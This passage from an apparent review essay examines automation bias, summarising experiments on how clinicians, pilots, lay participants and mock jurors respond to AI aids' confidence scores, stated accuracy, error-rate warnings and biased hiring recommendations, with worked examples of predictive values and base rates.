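The experiment was a hard test of confidence information because the information was misleading half the time. In one block of 30 decisions, the aid was right 25, 50 or 75% of the time, matching the confidence shown. In the other block, it was right 67% of the time, whatever confidence was shown. Price wanted to see whether people could tell the difference. Half of the participants started with the misleading block, and participants learned after every decision whether they were right, so they had some reason to conclude that the display was not worth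 reading.

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found a much stronger response to the aid's confidence. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by a message from an aid about a possible target. The message gave the aid's confidence as 75, 50 or 25%, and a target was present on that same percentage of trials. With clear images, students reported a target on 77, 52 and 34% of trials respectively.

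Those percentages come close to the probability matching that people show with unreliable alarms. Matching can be reasonable here, because students had also seen the image and could combine it with the aid's confidence. But they gained nothing from doing so. The averages imply that they were right about 70% of the time when the aid's confidence was at its highest (75%) or lowest (25%). Someone who reported a target at 75% and no target at 25%, without looking at the image, would have been right 75% of the time.

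Students mistakenly reported more targets as the aid's confidence rose. With clear images, they reported a target on 63% of the trials without one when the aid's confidence was 75%, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss liken this to automation bias, but some increase is justified because targets were more common when the aid's confidence was higher.

The aid's reputation had a less justifiable effect, as students gave the same stated confidence more weight when they thought it came from a better system. Spain and Bliss described the aid to some students as an advanced system with superior test scores and to others as an obsolete one, although it performed identically. With degraded images and a stated confidence of 50%, students who believed they had the advanced system reported a target on 68% of the trials that had none, compared with 58% for the others. A developer's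 marketing could influence reviewers in the same way, even when they see an accurate confidence score.

### When the aid is confidently wrong

Confidence scores help only if they are lower when the aid is wrong, which is not guaranteed. Price gives the example of a satellite navigation device whose confidence depends on the number of satellites it detects, the strength of their signals and the age of its maps. The device may have low confidence in correct directions because its signal is weak, or high confidence when it directs a driver down a road that closed last week, because a strong signal and recent maps don't reflect the closure.

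An icing aid could fail in the same way. Bragg and colleagues found that large atmospheric waves can slow an aircraft much as ice does. If the aid's confidence measured only how well its readings fitted the pattern for ice, it could be high when there was no ice. Their neural network estimated icing almost perfectly in simulated flights, but they attribute this mainly to simulated sensor readings that may be more accurate than real ones. Confidence scores based on such tests would probably be too high in real flights.

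Three hypothetical aids illustrate how much this matters. Each makes 100 diagnoses on a question with two possible answers and gets 70 right. Each shows high confidence in 70 of its diagnoses and low confidence in the other 30. One reviewer reverses every low-confidence diagnosis. Another checks the low-confidence diagnoses with a perfect test and accepts the rest.

| Aid | High-confidence advice right | Low-confidence advice right | Correct if the reviewer rejects low-confidence advice | Correct if the reviewer checks low-confidence advice |
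|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence usually low when wrong | 63 of 70 | 7 of 30 | 86 | 93 |
| Confidence unrelated to errors | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 58 | 79 |
| Confidence usually high when wrong | 42 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 44 | 72 |

With any of the three aids, a reviewer who accepted every diagnosis would be right 70 times out of 100. With the first aid, rejecting low-confidence advice and checking it are both clear improvements on this. With the second, rejecting low-confidence advice does harm, and checking it finds nine errors, the same number that checking 30 diagnoses at random would find on average. With the third, a reviewer who checks low-confidence advice finds only two of the 30 errors, because the other 28 have higher confidence scores.

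A misleading score can also cause errors by reviewers who examine the evidence. Suppose the third aid labels its high-confidence advice "90%", but only 60% of that advice is right. A pilot then notices something that is three times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. If the label were accurate, this observation would lower the odds in favour of the advice from 9:1 to 3:1, and the pilot should still follow it. The correct odds fall from 3:2 to 1:2, so the pilot should reject it. A pilot who trusts the label makes a commission error despite noticing the contrary evidence and weighing it correctly.

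To prevent this, an organisation has to measure how often the aid's advice is right at each confidence level, in the conditions where people use it. The icing aid's 89% and 25% and the vehicle aid's 90% and 60% are figures of this kind. They are predictive values, so they can change with the base rate.

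## Reader studies in medicine

Medical researchers usually test a diagnostic aid with a reader study, in which clinicians judge the same scans with and without the aid. The researchers already know the diagnosis for each scan, so they can mark every answer right or wrong. Often they use a sham aid and write its output themselves, so they can control how often it is wrong and on which scans.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read 90 chest radiographs four times, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked alone in the first session and saw results from a sham AI system in the other three. The system was wrong on 12 radiographs, with eight false alarms and four misses. Because each radiologist had already judged every image alone, the researchers could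 see when a wrong AI result led a radiologist to abandon a correct answer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says his team's work showed this can happen.

### How far wrong suggestions sway readers

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the experiment in *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A sham AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

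| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between the columns overstates the harm that the wrong suggestions did. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) makes clear that the higher figures are for correct advice, which may have raised them above what the radiologists would have scored alone.

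The inexperienced radiologists also misclassified about a fifth of the mammograms for which the system suggested the right category. They rejected right suggestions at about the same rate as they corrected wrong ones, so there is little sign that they could tell the two apart, although some may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category. Accepting all 40 suggestions would have scored 70%. If the averages in the table held across those 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and the very experienced ones about 71%. Accurately telling the inexperienced group that the system was right 70% of the time could therefore have given them a reason to follow it more.

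An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes measured omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median hit rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The same readers saw the same cases both times, so the difference measures the harm done by the AI's misses, although ten readers are too few to estimate its size precisely.

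In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial program instead of a sham. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program's marks and once without. On ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, most often a loop in a blood vessel.

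Three of the readers were trainees with no more than a year of neuroradiology. Without the program, they were certain in 19 of their 30 judgments that these harmless spots were not aneurysms. When the program marked the spots, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. Among three board-certified radiologists, certain judgments fell from 18 to 14, which could have been due to chance. Three specialists in neuroradiology were certain 19 times out of 30 both with and without the program.

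The specialists seem to have done better than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong, though three specialists are a very small sample. The difference may come from the tasks. Sánchez suggests that a flag pointing to one spot on an image is easy to check, whereas a suggested conclusion takes more work.

The program also helped the trainees, who found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the program. The share of patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but this change was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues chose ten of the scans because the program had correctly found an aneurysm in them, so their study provides little evidence about the aneurysms the program misses.

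### Telling clinicians that a tool can be wrong

Elnaeem writes that clinicians reading chest radiographs followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. This would be strong evidence against disclosure, but the only work in Elnaeem's reference list that fits the description does not support the claim. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) told physicians nearly the opposite, that the advice came from a source whose hit rate and false alarm rate were "on par with experts in the field".

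In the experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, with advice that was wrong for two of the patients. Human experts had written all the advice, but one condition presented it as the work of an AI model and the other as that of an experienced radiologist. Radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%, as calculated from the shares of physicians who rejected neither, one or both.

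Since both versions described the source as equally good, the experiment can't show what effect that description had. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but their diagnoses were about as accurate either way, which shows that a lower opinion of advice doesn't always change behaviour. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, whatever the physician proposed instead, so their accuracy figures measure detection of wrong advice better than final diagnoses.

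Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested the effect of warning radiologists about AI. Across two experiments, 92 radiologists classified both breasts in 15 mammogram examinations, with suggestions from a sham AI system that was wrong on eight of the 30 classifications. In one experiment, radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its potential, or both, or watched no video. Radiologists in all the groups tended to follow the suggestions, including the wrong ones. The videos dealt with medical AI in general, so a radiologist could accept everything in them and still trust this particular system.

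*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* varied the tutorial that introduced radiologists to an aid for lung scans and also found no significant effect. The radiologists changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments after seeing the aid's output, which left little room for the tutorial to make a difference.

Longer training does not remove automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

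*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that a stronger warning worked, though it tested volunteers with no medical training. The volunteers learned to find masses in mammograms, then used an aid that drew red boxes around suspicious areas. The boxes marked the right place in 60% of images with a mass and appeared on 25% of images without one. In the first experiment, 20 people read that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer, another 20 read that the boxes greatly helped, and the two groups performed alike.

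The second experiment used stronger wording, telling people either to use the boxes or to ignore them. People who received the warning made fewer false alarms and missed fewer masses when the box was in the wrong place, and they still benefited from correct boxes, so they were better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. But the experiment compared a warning with praise, and praise may have caused some of the difference by increasing overreliance. The instruction to ignore the boxes also went well beyond information about their errors.

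Scepticism towards a tool can help people correct its errors without improving the final result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readings made after an AI's first reading with those made after a human's. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

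Showing an aid's certainty about each case has had a small benefit. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists became 2.8% more accurate with an aid that displayed both its certainty and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The heatmap alone did not help, and the radiologists' willingness to change a diagnosis depended most on the certainty shown.

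### What reviews of the remedies found

In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias from medicine and other fields. The remedies they list are training users, emphasizing their accountability, changing where advice appears on the screen, showing updated confidence levels, and giving information instead of a recommendation. Only the confidence levels are numbers about reliability, and they apply case by case, like those McGuirl and Sarter tested on pilots. Few experiments supported any single remedy.

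Later reviews offer more evidence of automation bias than of ways to reduce it. None of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraises tested whether showing clinicians an error rate helps them. Sánchez also warns that explanations produced after a prediction can raise trust without helping clinicians tell correct output from incorrect output. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, recommend training, better communication between disciplines and standard procedures for reading scans. Elnaeem recommends that sonographers check every automated measurement against the image, but notes that no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong advice during live scanning.

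### False discovery and false omission rates

Clinicians can use two error rates to judge how likely a tool's output is to be wrong. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are not real targets (one minus the positive predictive value). The false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that are real targets (one minus the negative predictive value).

A tool can perform poorly and still have a low false omission rate. Sánchez cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the model had a hit rate of 33% and a false alarm rate of 17%. Of its alerts, 12% were right, so its false discovery rate was 88%. These figures imply that about 7% of the stays involved sepsis and that the false omission rate was about 5%. A doctor who saw only the false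 omission rate might be reassured when the model gave no alert, although it missed two-thirds of the cases. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before anyone had independently evaluated it, so they had no independently checked rates to show their staff.

Experiments that show these two rates to clinicians are hard to find. Bernstein and colleagues showed them to mock jurors in a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, so their results are about the people who judge a reviewer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient's lawyers when the case did not mention AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found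 it.

Some jurors were also told the AI's error rate. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, they were given a false omission rate of 1% if the AI had missed the abnormality, or a false discovery rate of 50% if it had found it. In the brain bleed case, support for the patient's side fell from half to a third when jurors were told the false omission rate.

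Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic, and that once they know it makes errors, they become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This explanation fits the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, but in the brain bleed case just described they agreed. Jurors there may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable program must have been hard to see. That reasoning is weak without the base rate, because if 1% of patients have a bleed, even a program that never flags anything has a false omission rate of 1%.

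Jurors' views can still affect how clinicians use a tool. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up on the program's findings even when they doubted them. Telling such radiologists the false discovery rate might change their confidence in a finding but not whether they follow up on it.

### Expected prevalence, and prevalence in the clinic

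Researchers have also told radiologists how common disease is in the images they are reading. In 2011 Reed and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists look for nodules in 30 chest images, of which 15 were abnormal. Each radiologist read the set twice. Before each reading, the researchers said that nine, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal, or gave no number. The number had no significant effect on how well the radiologists separated abnormal images from normal ones, but those who expected more abnormal images spent longer looking at the images. The experiment did not involve AI, but it suggests that accurately telling readers that disease is rare could lead them to search less thoroughly.

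Kunar and Watson's third experiment tested the strong warning on people using an aid when targets were rare, with a mass in 10% of the images instead of 50%. The warning again reduced false alarms, but it no longer reduced misses. If the aid's boxes were as accurate as before, only about 20% of them now marked a mass, compared with 57% in the earlier experiments. People therefore had better reason to distrust a box, but that distrust doesn't by itself make anyone search the rest of an image more carefully.

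Most reader studies include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than clinicians see in practice. About 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm, but around half of the scans in the aneurysm study showed one. Suppose a program flags 95% of scans with an aneurysm and 10% of those without. If half of the scans show an aneurysm, about 10% of the flagged scans will not have one (the false discovery rate), and about 5% of the unflagged scans will (the false omission rate). If 2% of the scans show an aneurysm, the false discovery rate is 84% and the false omission rate is 0.1%. A study that gave readers the rates for the first set of scans would not show how they respond to the rates for the second.

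The balance of benefit and harm also changes when aneurysms are rarer. In a clinic where 20 of 1,000 people scanned have an aneurysm, a program might find all 20 and wrongly mark 98 of the other scans. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, it would help trainees like those in the aneurysm study find about six more aneurysms and lead them to report about 15 more false ones. In a set with equal numbers of scans with and without aneurysms, the same rates give two extra aneurysms found for each extra false report. The readers in the study thought missing an aneurysm was much worse than a false alarm, so they might still accept the clinic's less favourable ratio.

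Reader studies also make a tool's misses unusually common. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. If an AI system missed one in ten of these roughly eight cancers, a radiologist would see a cancer it had missed about once in 1,250 examinations. Readers in the eye-tracking study saw several in 60. Such frequent errors may have made them more alert than they would be at work, in which case the study understates the problem. Kunar and Watson also cite evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare, with or without an aid.

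Radiologists can be susceptible to an aid's wrong advice without the aid making screening worse overall. Sánchez reports that the MASAI trial randomised more than 105,000 women, and that reading with AI found more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists, which found 5.0 per 1,000. The two procedures cleared healthy women equally often. Conti and colleagues explain that radiologists in the AI group first read each examination without the program's marks and then looked at any marks. The trial compared the whole procedure with standard reading, so it can't show how much this order of reading protected the radiologists from the program's errors.

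## Experiments on AI advice and risk scores

Radiologists are expensive to recruit, so reader studies can rarely compare more than a few versions of an aid. Researchers who study advice from machine-learning models, which learn from past cases to predict new ones, mostly recruit members of the public online. This lets them assign hundreds of people to each version of a label.

In a typical experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the model's answer and may then change their own. Researchers often report the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements after which the participant adopts the model's answer. On a yes-or-no question, either the person or the model must be right whenever they disagree. If people switch equally often whether the model is right or wrong, and never abandon an answer the model shares, then

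final accuracy = own accuracy + switch rate × (model's accuracy − own accuracy)

Suppose people get 65% right alone and the model gets 80%. If people switch to the model's answer in 30% of disagreements, their final accuracy is 69.5%, and if they switch in 45%, it is about 72%. Accuracy rises even though nobody has become better at spotting the model's mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues make this point generally in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, and add that two remedies can raise accuracy by the same amount while one makes people follow the model more and the other less.

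### What a stated accuracy changes

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about a speed date, including one person's ratings of the other, and predicted whether the person who gave the ratings would want a second date. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own.

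In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged 40 speed dates. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95% of a large set of speed daters, and saw a reminder of this with every prediction. All four statements were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They then chose 40 dates on which the four models made identical predictions. These shared predictions were right 80% of the time, so the 95% figure, though true, overstated the model's accuracy on the cases participants saw. The same can happen to a reviewer whose cases differ from the developer's test data.

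*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the results from before participants had any feedback. People who saw no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with about 75% of the model's predictions and switched to the model's answer after about 30% of disagreements. Stated accuracies of 60% and 70% didn't change either rate, but 90% and 95% raised agreement to about 80%.

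People who knew that the model was wrong four times in ten followed it about as often as people who knew nothing about its errors. They may have assumed from the start that a program would be mediocre at predicting romance. Showing the error rate changed how often people followed the model only when the rate was low.

After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%. The accuracy figure stated earlier had much less effect on how often they followed the model on the other 20 dates. It accounted for about 6% of the variation in switch rates before the screen and about 1.4% afterwards. Yin et al. found that the effect remained statistically significant, although He et al. describe it as cancelled out.

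Two further experiments varied how well the model performed.

| Experiment | Participants | Stated accuracy | Accuracy on the first 20 dates | Effect of the stated figure after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 | None, 60, 70, 90 or 95% | 80% | Smaller but significant |
| Second | 757 | 60 or 90% | 55 or 100% | Significant at 100%, not at 55% |
| Third | 1,042 | 50 or 90% | 55, 80 or 100% | Substantial at every level |

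In the third experiment, the model's stated accuracy still affected how often people followed it after they had seen it perform poorly. This was not the case in the second experiment, perhaps because the stated accuracies were closer together (60 and 90%, rather than 50 and 90%). In the third experiment, the performance people had seen also affected how often they followed the model later, whatever its stated accuracy.

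Yin and colleagues looked for the rule people used to update their trust in the model. Their data suggested that people compared their own accuracy with the model's, both of which appeared on the feedback screen. People trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Few reviewers see their own accuracy beside the tool's at work.

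These experiments are the best evidence that showing people a tool's accuracy figure can change how often they follow it. They show much less about whether people followed the tool when it was right rather than when it was wrong, since Yin and colleagues counted agreement with correct and incorrect predictions together.

### Explaining the figure

People may follow an accurate model too little because they don't grasp what its accuracy means. In a study by He and colleagues, 281 people decided on loan applications with advice from a system that was 75% accurate. The researchers compared people who had no information about the system with people who saw its accuracy. They also tried explaining the figure with analogies to something familiar, such as (to invent an example) a weather forecast that is right on three days in four.

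The analogies did not help people rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. They did not help participants who were poor with numbers either. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw analogies from several subject areas, in case the first ones had been badly chosen, and the result was the same. When an analogy succeeded, it slightly raised people's trust in the system but did not change what they did.

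He and colleagues suspect that participants followed the system too little because they overestimated their own ability. Someone who gets 60% of loans right but believes they get 80% right would see good reason to overrule a system labelled "75%", and understanding the label better would only strengthen that reason. He and colleagues take this explanation from earlier research and propose studying it further. If it's correct, the useful number to add is the reviewer's own error rate, which an organisation could measure by mixing in cases with known answers.

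*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that telling people about a system's accuracy could increase their reliance on it. In more recent research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, expressions of uncertainty could reduce people's reliance. Designers who want reviewers to be more cautious may therefore do better to mark individual doubtful answers than to show an overall accuracy score.

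### Confidence and a stated base rate

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested displays of AI uncertainty on 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer, most of them young and highly educated. Participants were told beforehand that about 20% of the lesions would be cancerous. They then looked at photographs of 15 skin lesions, three of them cancerous, and judged each one before seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right for 12 of the 15.

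Even so, they called 59% of the lesions cancer in their first answers. They were right on 79% of the cancers and 47% of the harmless lesions. Cao and colleagues attribute the frequent "cancer" answers to caution about missing a cancer, and someone who thinks a miss is far worse than a false alarm should say "cancer" more often than the base rate. But every group was told the base rate, so the experiment can't show whether hearing it made people say "cancer" less often.

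Each participant saw either no AI confidence or one of three displays: the model's raw percentage, a percentage corrected to match how often the model was right, or a sentence about 100 similar lesions. None of the displays reduced overreliance. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the participant switched to the wrong answer 44% of the time with no confidence shown, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 57% with the sentence. These differences were not statistically significant.

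The counts that Cao and colleagues report can also be used to test whether participants could tell right advice from wrong. Participants made 750 judgments in all.

| | Participant first right | Participant first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 311 | 289 |
| AI wrong | 86 | 64 |

Participants switched to the AI's answer in 46 of the 86 cases (53%) where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Judging from the final error count, they also switched in about 150 of the 289 cases (52%) where they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, which is what the formula gives for people who cannot tell good advice from bad. They would have scored 80% if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

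The sentence about 100 lesions made participants switch more often when the AI was more confident, whereas the percentages had no detectable effect of this kind. Cao and colleagues credit the frequency format, but the wording may have helped for another reason. For a confidence of 72%, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. A hurried reader could take this as 51 in 100. At 95% confidence, the same reading would give about 90 in 100. This misreading would widen the gap between the two confidence levels from 23 points to nearly 40, and participants may simply have reacted to the larger gap.

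Relying on the AI's confidence was also risky in this set. One of its three errors was a cancer that it classified as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had recognised the cancer on their own.

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), people saw a model's confidence together with its stated accuracy, and the confidence had little effect on how much they relied on the model. By contrast, Cao and colleagues describe an experiment on detecting deception in which any stated accuracy increased reliance, even 50% on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than a coin toss.

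*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares ways of presenting AI predictions on a task where people alone got only 24.6% right. With AI predictions, they got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and also seeing predicted probabilities, heatmaps or explanations written by a language model made no significant difference. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for those who saw the written explanations, but they also followed fewer of its right predictions (76% compared with 84%). These last two comparisons are only descriptive, but they seem to show the familiar trade-off between following wrong predictions and rejecting right ones.

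### A model trained on the wrong base rates

The dengue experiment by von Felten and colleagues compared a model trained on too many dengue cases with one trained on balanced data. Each patient had a list of ten symptoms that could fit a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants, who all lived in the United Kingdom, chose a disease, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They judged 60 patients with each model.

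The experiment involved several conflicting sets of base rates.

| Source | Mix of diseases |
|---|---|
| Descriptions given to participants | Colds the most prevalent human disease, influenza common, dengue very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe |
| Training data of the balanced model | One third each |
| Training data of the unbalanced model | About 90% dengue |
| Patients shown with the balanced model | Roughly equal numbers |
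| Patients shown with the unbalanced model | Dengue over-represented |

Von Felten and colleagues told participants that a company was testing two screening tools for use in Europe, but did not mention the training data or either model's accuracy. On an equal mix of diseases, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced model 73%. But the researchers picked 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each, so on the patients that participants saw, both models were right half the time and differed only in their pattern of errors.

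| Participants' response, on average | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 55% | 12% |
| First answer right, AI wrong: switched to the AI's answer | 42% | 25% |

The unbalanced model reduced overreliance, measured as the share of correct first answers that participants abandoned for wrong advice, but it reduced the correct use of advice far more. With the balanced model, participants switched more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. With the unbalanced model, they switched more often when the AI was wrong. Counting only how often participants followed wrong advice would have made the unbalanced model look better, although it was the worse tool.

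Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the many dengue diagnoses and lost faith in the model. The base rates they had heard offer another explanation. Someone who believes that dengue is very rare in Europe will reject most advice that says "dengue". They will then keep their correct answers when the patient has a cold, but miss the patients who do have dengue. Dengue patients were common in the experiment, so participants who applied the stated base rate would score badly. All participants heard the base rates, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

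But participants did not fully use the base rates. The researchers estimated by regression that dengue made up about a quarter of first answers at the start, fewer than colds but far too many for a disease with six local cases.

The unbalanced model also affected the answers people gave before they saw its advice. Over the session, these first answers drifted towards dengue, whereas with the balanced model they drifted away from it. The researchers interpret this as the model's skew and people's base-rate neglect reinforcing each other. They acknowledge that anchoring, in which early answers pull later ones towards them, could also contribute.

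Nobody saw an error rate, so the study offers evidence about automation bias but does not test whether disclosure reduces it. The results do suggest disclosing the predictive value of each diagnosis. That would have distinguished the two models, whereas a single accuracy figure would not, because both were equally accurate on the patients participants saw. If reviewers knew that the tool's dengue diagnoses were usually wrong, they would know which advice to doubt. Von Felten and colleagues propose showing users the makeup of the training data, for instance with rows of small icons.

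### The warning that Wisconsin requires

Courts have tried a remedy in words. When Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin, the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose calculation the developer kept secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them determine the sentence. It also required a written warning in any presentence report that contains one. The warning must tell the judge that:

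- the developer treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how the program weighs its factors
- scores rest on data about groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether the program rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and no one has yet validated it on people in Wisconsin
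- its developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The warning contains no error rate. Its fourth point comes closest to the base-rate problem, since a score calibrated on one population can be wrong for another, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the error. Like the videos about medical AI that radiologists watched, the warning gives the judge the same reason to doubt every score.

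Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested this in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience but no legal training. The participants decided whether to grant bail to defendants from 50 past cases, and the researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made no real difference, and neither did adding that the program's predictions were not very accurate. Because it included that statement about accuracy, this experiment comes closest to directly testing error-rate disclosure for a tool that assesses people.

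Engel and Grgić-Hlača then added feedback, payment for correct judgments and strong graphical warnings. Participants followed the advice less, but they mainly departed from it when it was closer to the truth, so they became worse at choosing when to be sceptical.

A judge who sets bail must also weigh the harm of jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A participant might reasonably raise their estimate of risk from 30% to 40% and still grant bail, so unchanged decisions do not prove that people ignored the warning. The lack of any improvement in identifying reoffenders is harder to explain this way.

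### Hiring with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, examined a different failure, advice that favours one racial group. They had 528 people in the United States choose three of five applicants for a job. Two of the applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. An earlier group of raters had judged these four to have about equally strong work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants had four minutes per job, and in most trials they saw which applicants a simulated AI recommended.

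People chose White and non-White applicants about equally often when they saw no recommendations or when the system recommended one applicant from each group. When the system recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other, people favored the recommended group.

| Type of job | System recommends only White applicants | System recommends only non-White applicants |
|---|---|---|
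| High-status | 90% chose mostly White applicants | 91% chose mostly non-White applicants |
| Low-status | 85% chose mostly White applicants | 86% chose mostly non-White applicants |

Wilson and colleagues tested how a system's bias spreads to people's choices, not the effect of disclosing error rates. They did not tell participants about the bias or the system's accuracy. They said only that they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient.

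The 90% figure is also an imperfect measure of automation bias. Participants who chose three of four equally qualified applicants were deciding which one to leave out. Using the system's advice to break the tie did not lower the quality of their choices, and a participant who saw two White applicants recommended once had little reason to suspect the system was unfair. The unfairness lies in the pattern across many jobs, which no one could see from a single job.

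The case for disclosure is stronger here than in most of the experiments so far, because the right number would give reviewers information they could not get by checking one case carefully. A useful label would show how often the system recommended equally qualified applicants from each group. Showing how often its recommended applicants were qualified would not help, because the system never recommended the unqualified applicant and the figure would have been 100%.

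It is uncertain whether people would act on it. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when the system favoured non-White applicants for high-status jobs. Similarly, the radiologists who rated advice worse when they thought it came from AI were still influenced by it.

An implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, showed some promise as an intervention. Half the participants took the test first, and their choices tended to move about 13 points towards applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The comparisons within individual groups were not statistically significant, so the size of this effect is doubtful.

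### Lay participants, low stakes and feedback

Most of these participants had no training in the task and faced no penalty for mistakes. In the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, half the participants earned an extra ten cents for each correct prediction, up to $4 on top of a payment of $1.50. The bonus did not change how often they followed the model or how much the stated accuracy affected them. The researchers caution that larger stakes, such as those in a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might have an effect. In the dengue experiment, everyone received the full accuracy bonus of £0.50 regardless of their score.

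It is unclear whether higher stakes would make people rely on a tool more or less. A detective who could send the wrong man to prison may check more carefully than an online study participant. But a reviewer may also fear that an employer will blame them for overruling a tool that proves right, as the radiologists did when they felt obliged to follow up on a program's findings. Experience might matter less than it seems, since participants' hiring experience did not help explain how they responded to the biased recommendations. However, most had little hiring experience, so this result does not show how professional recruiters would respond.

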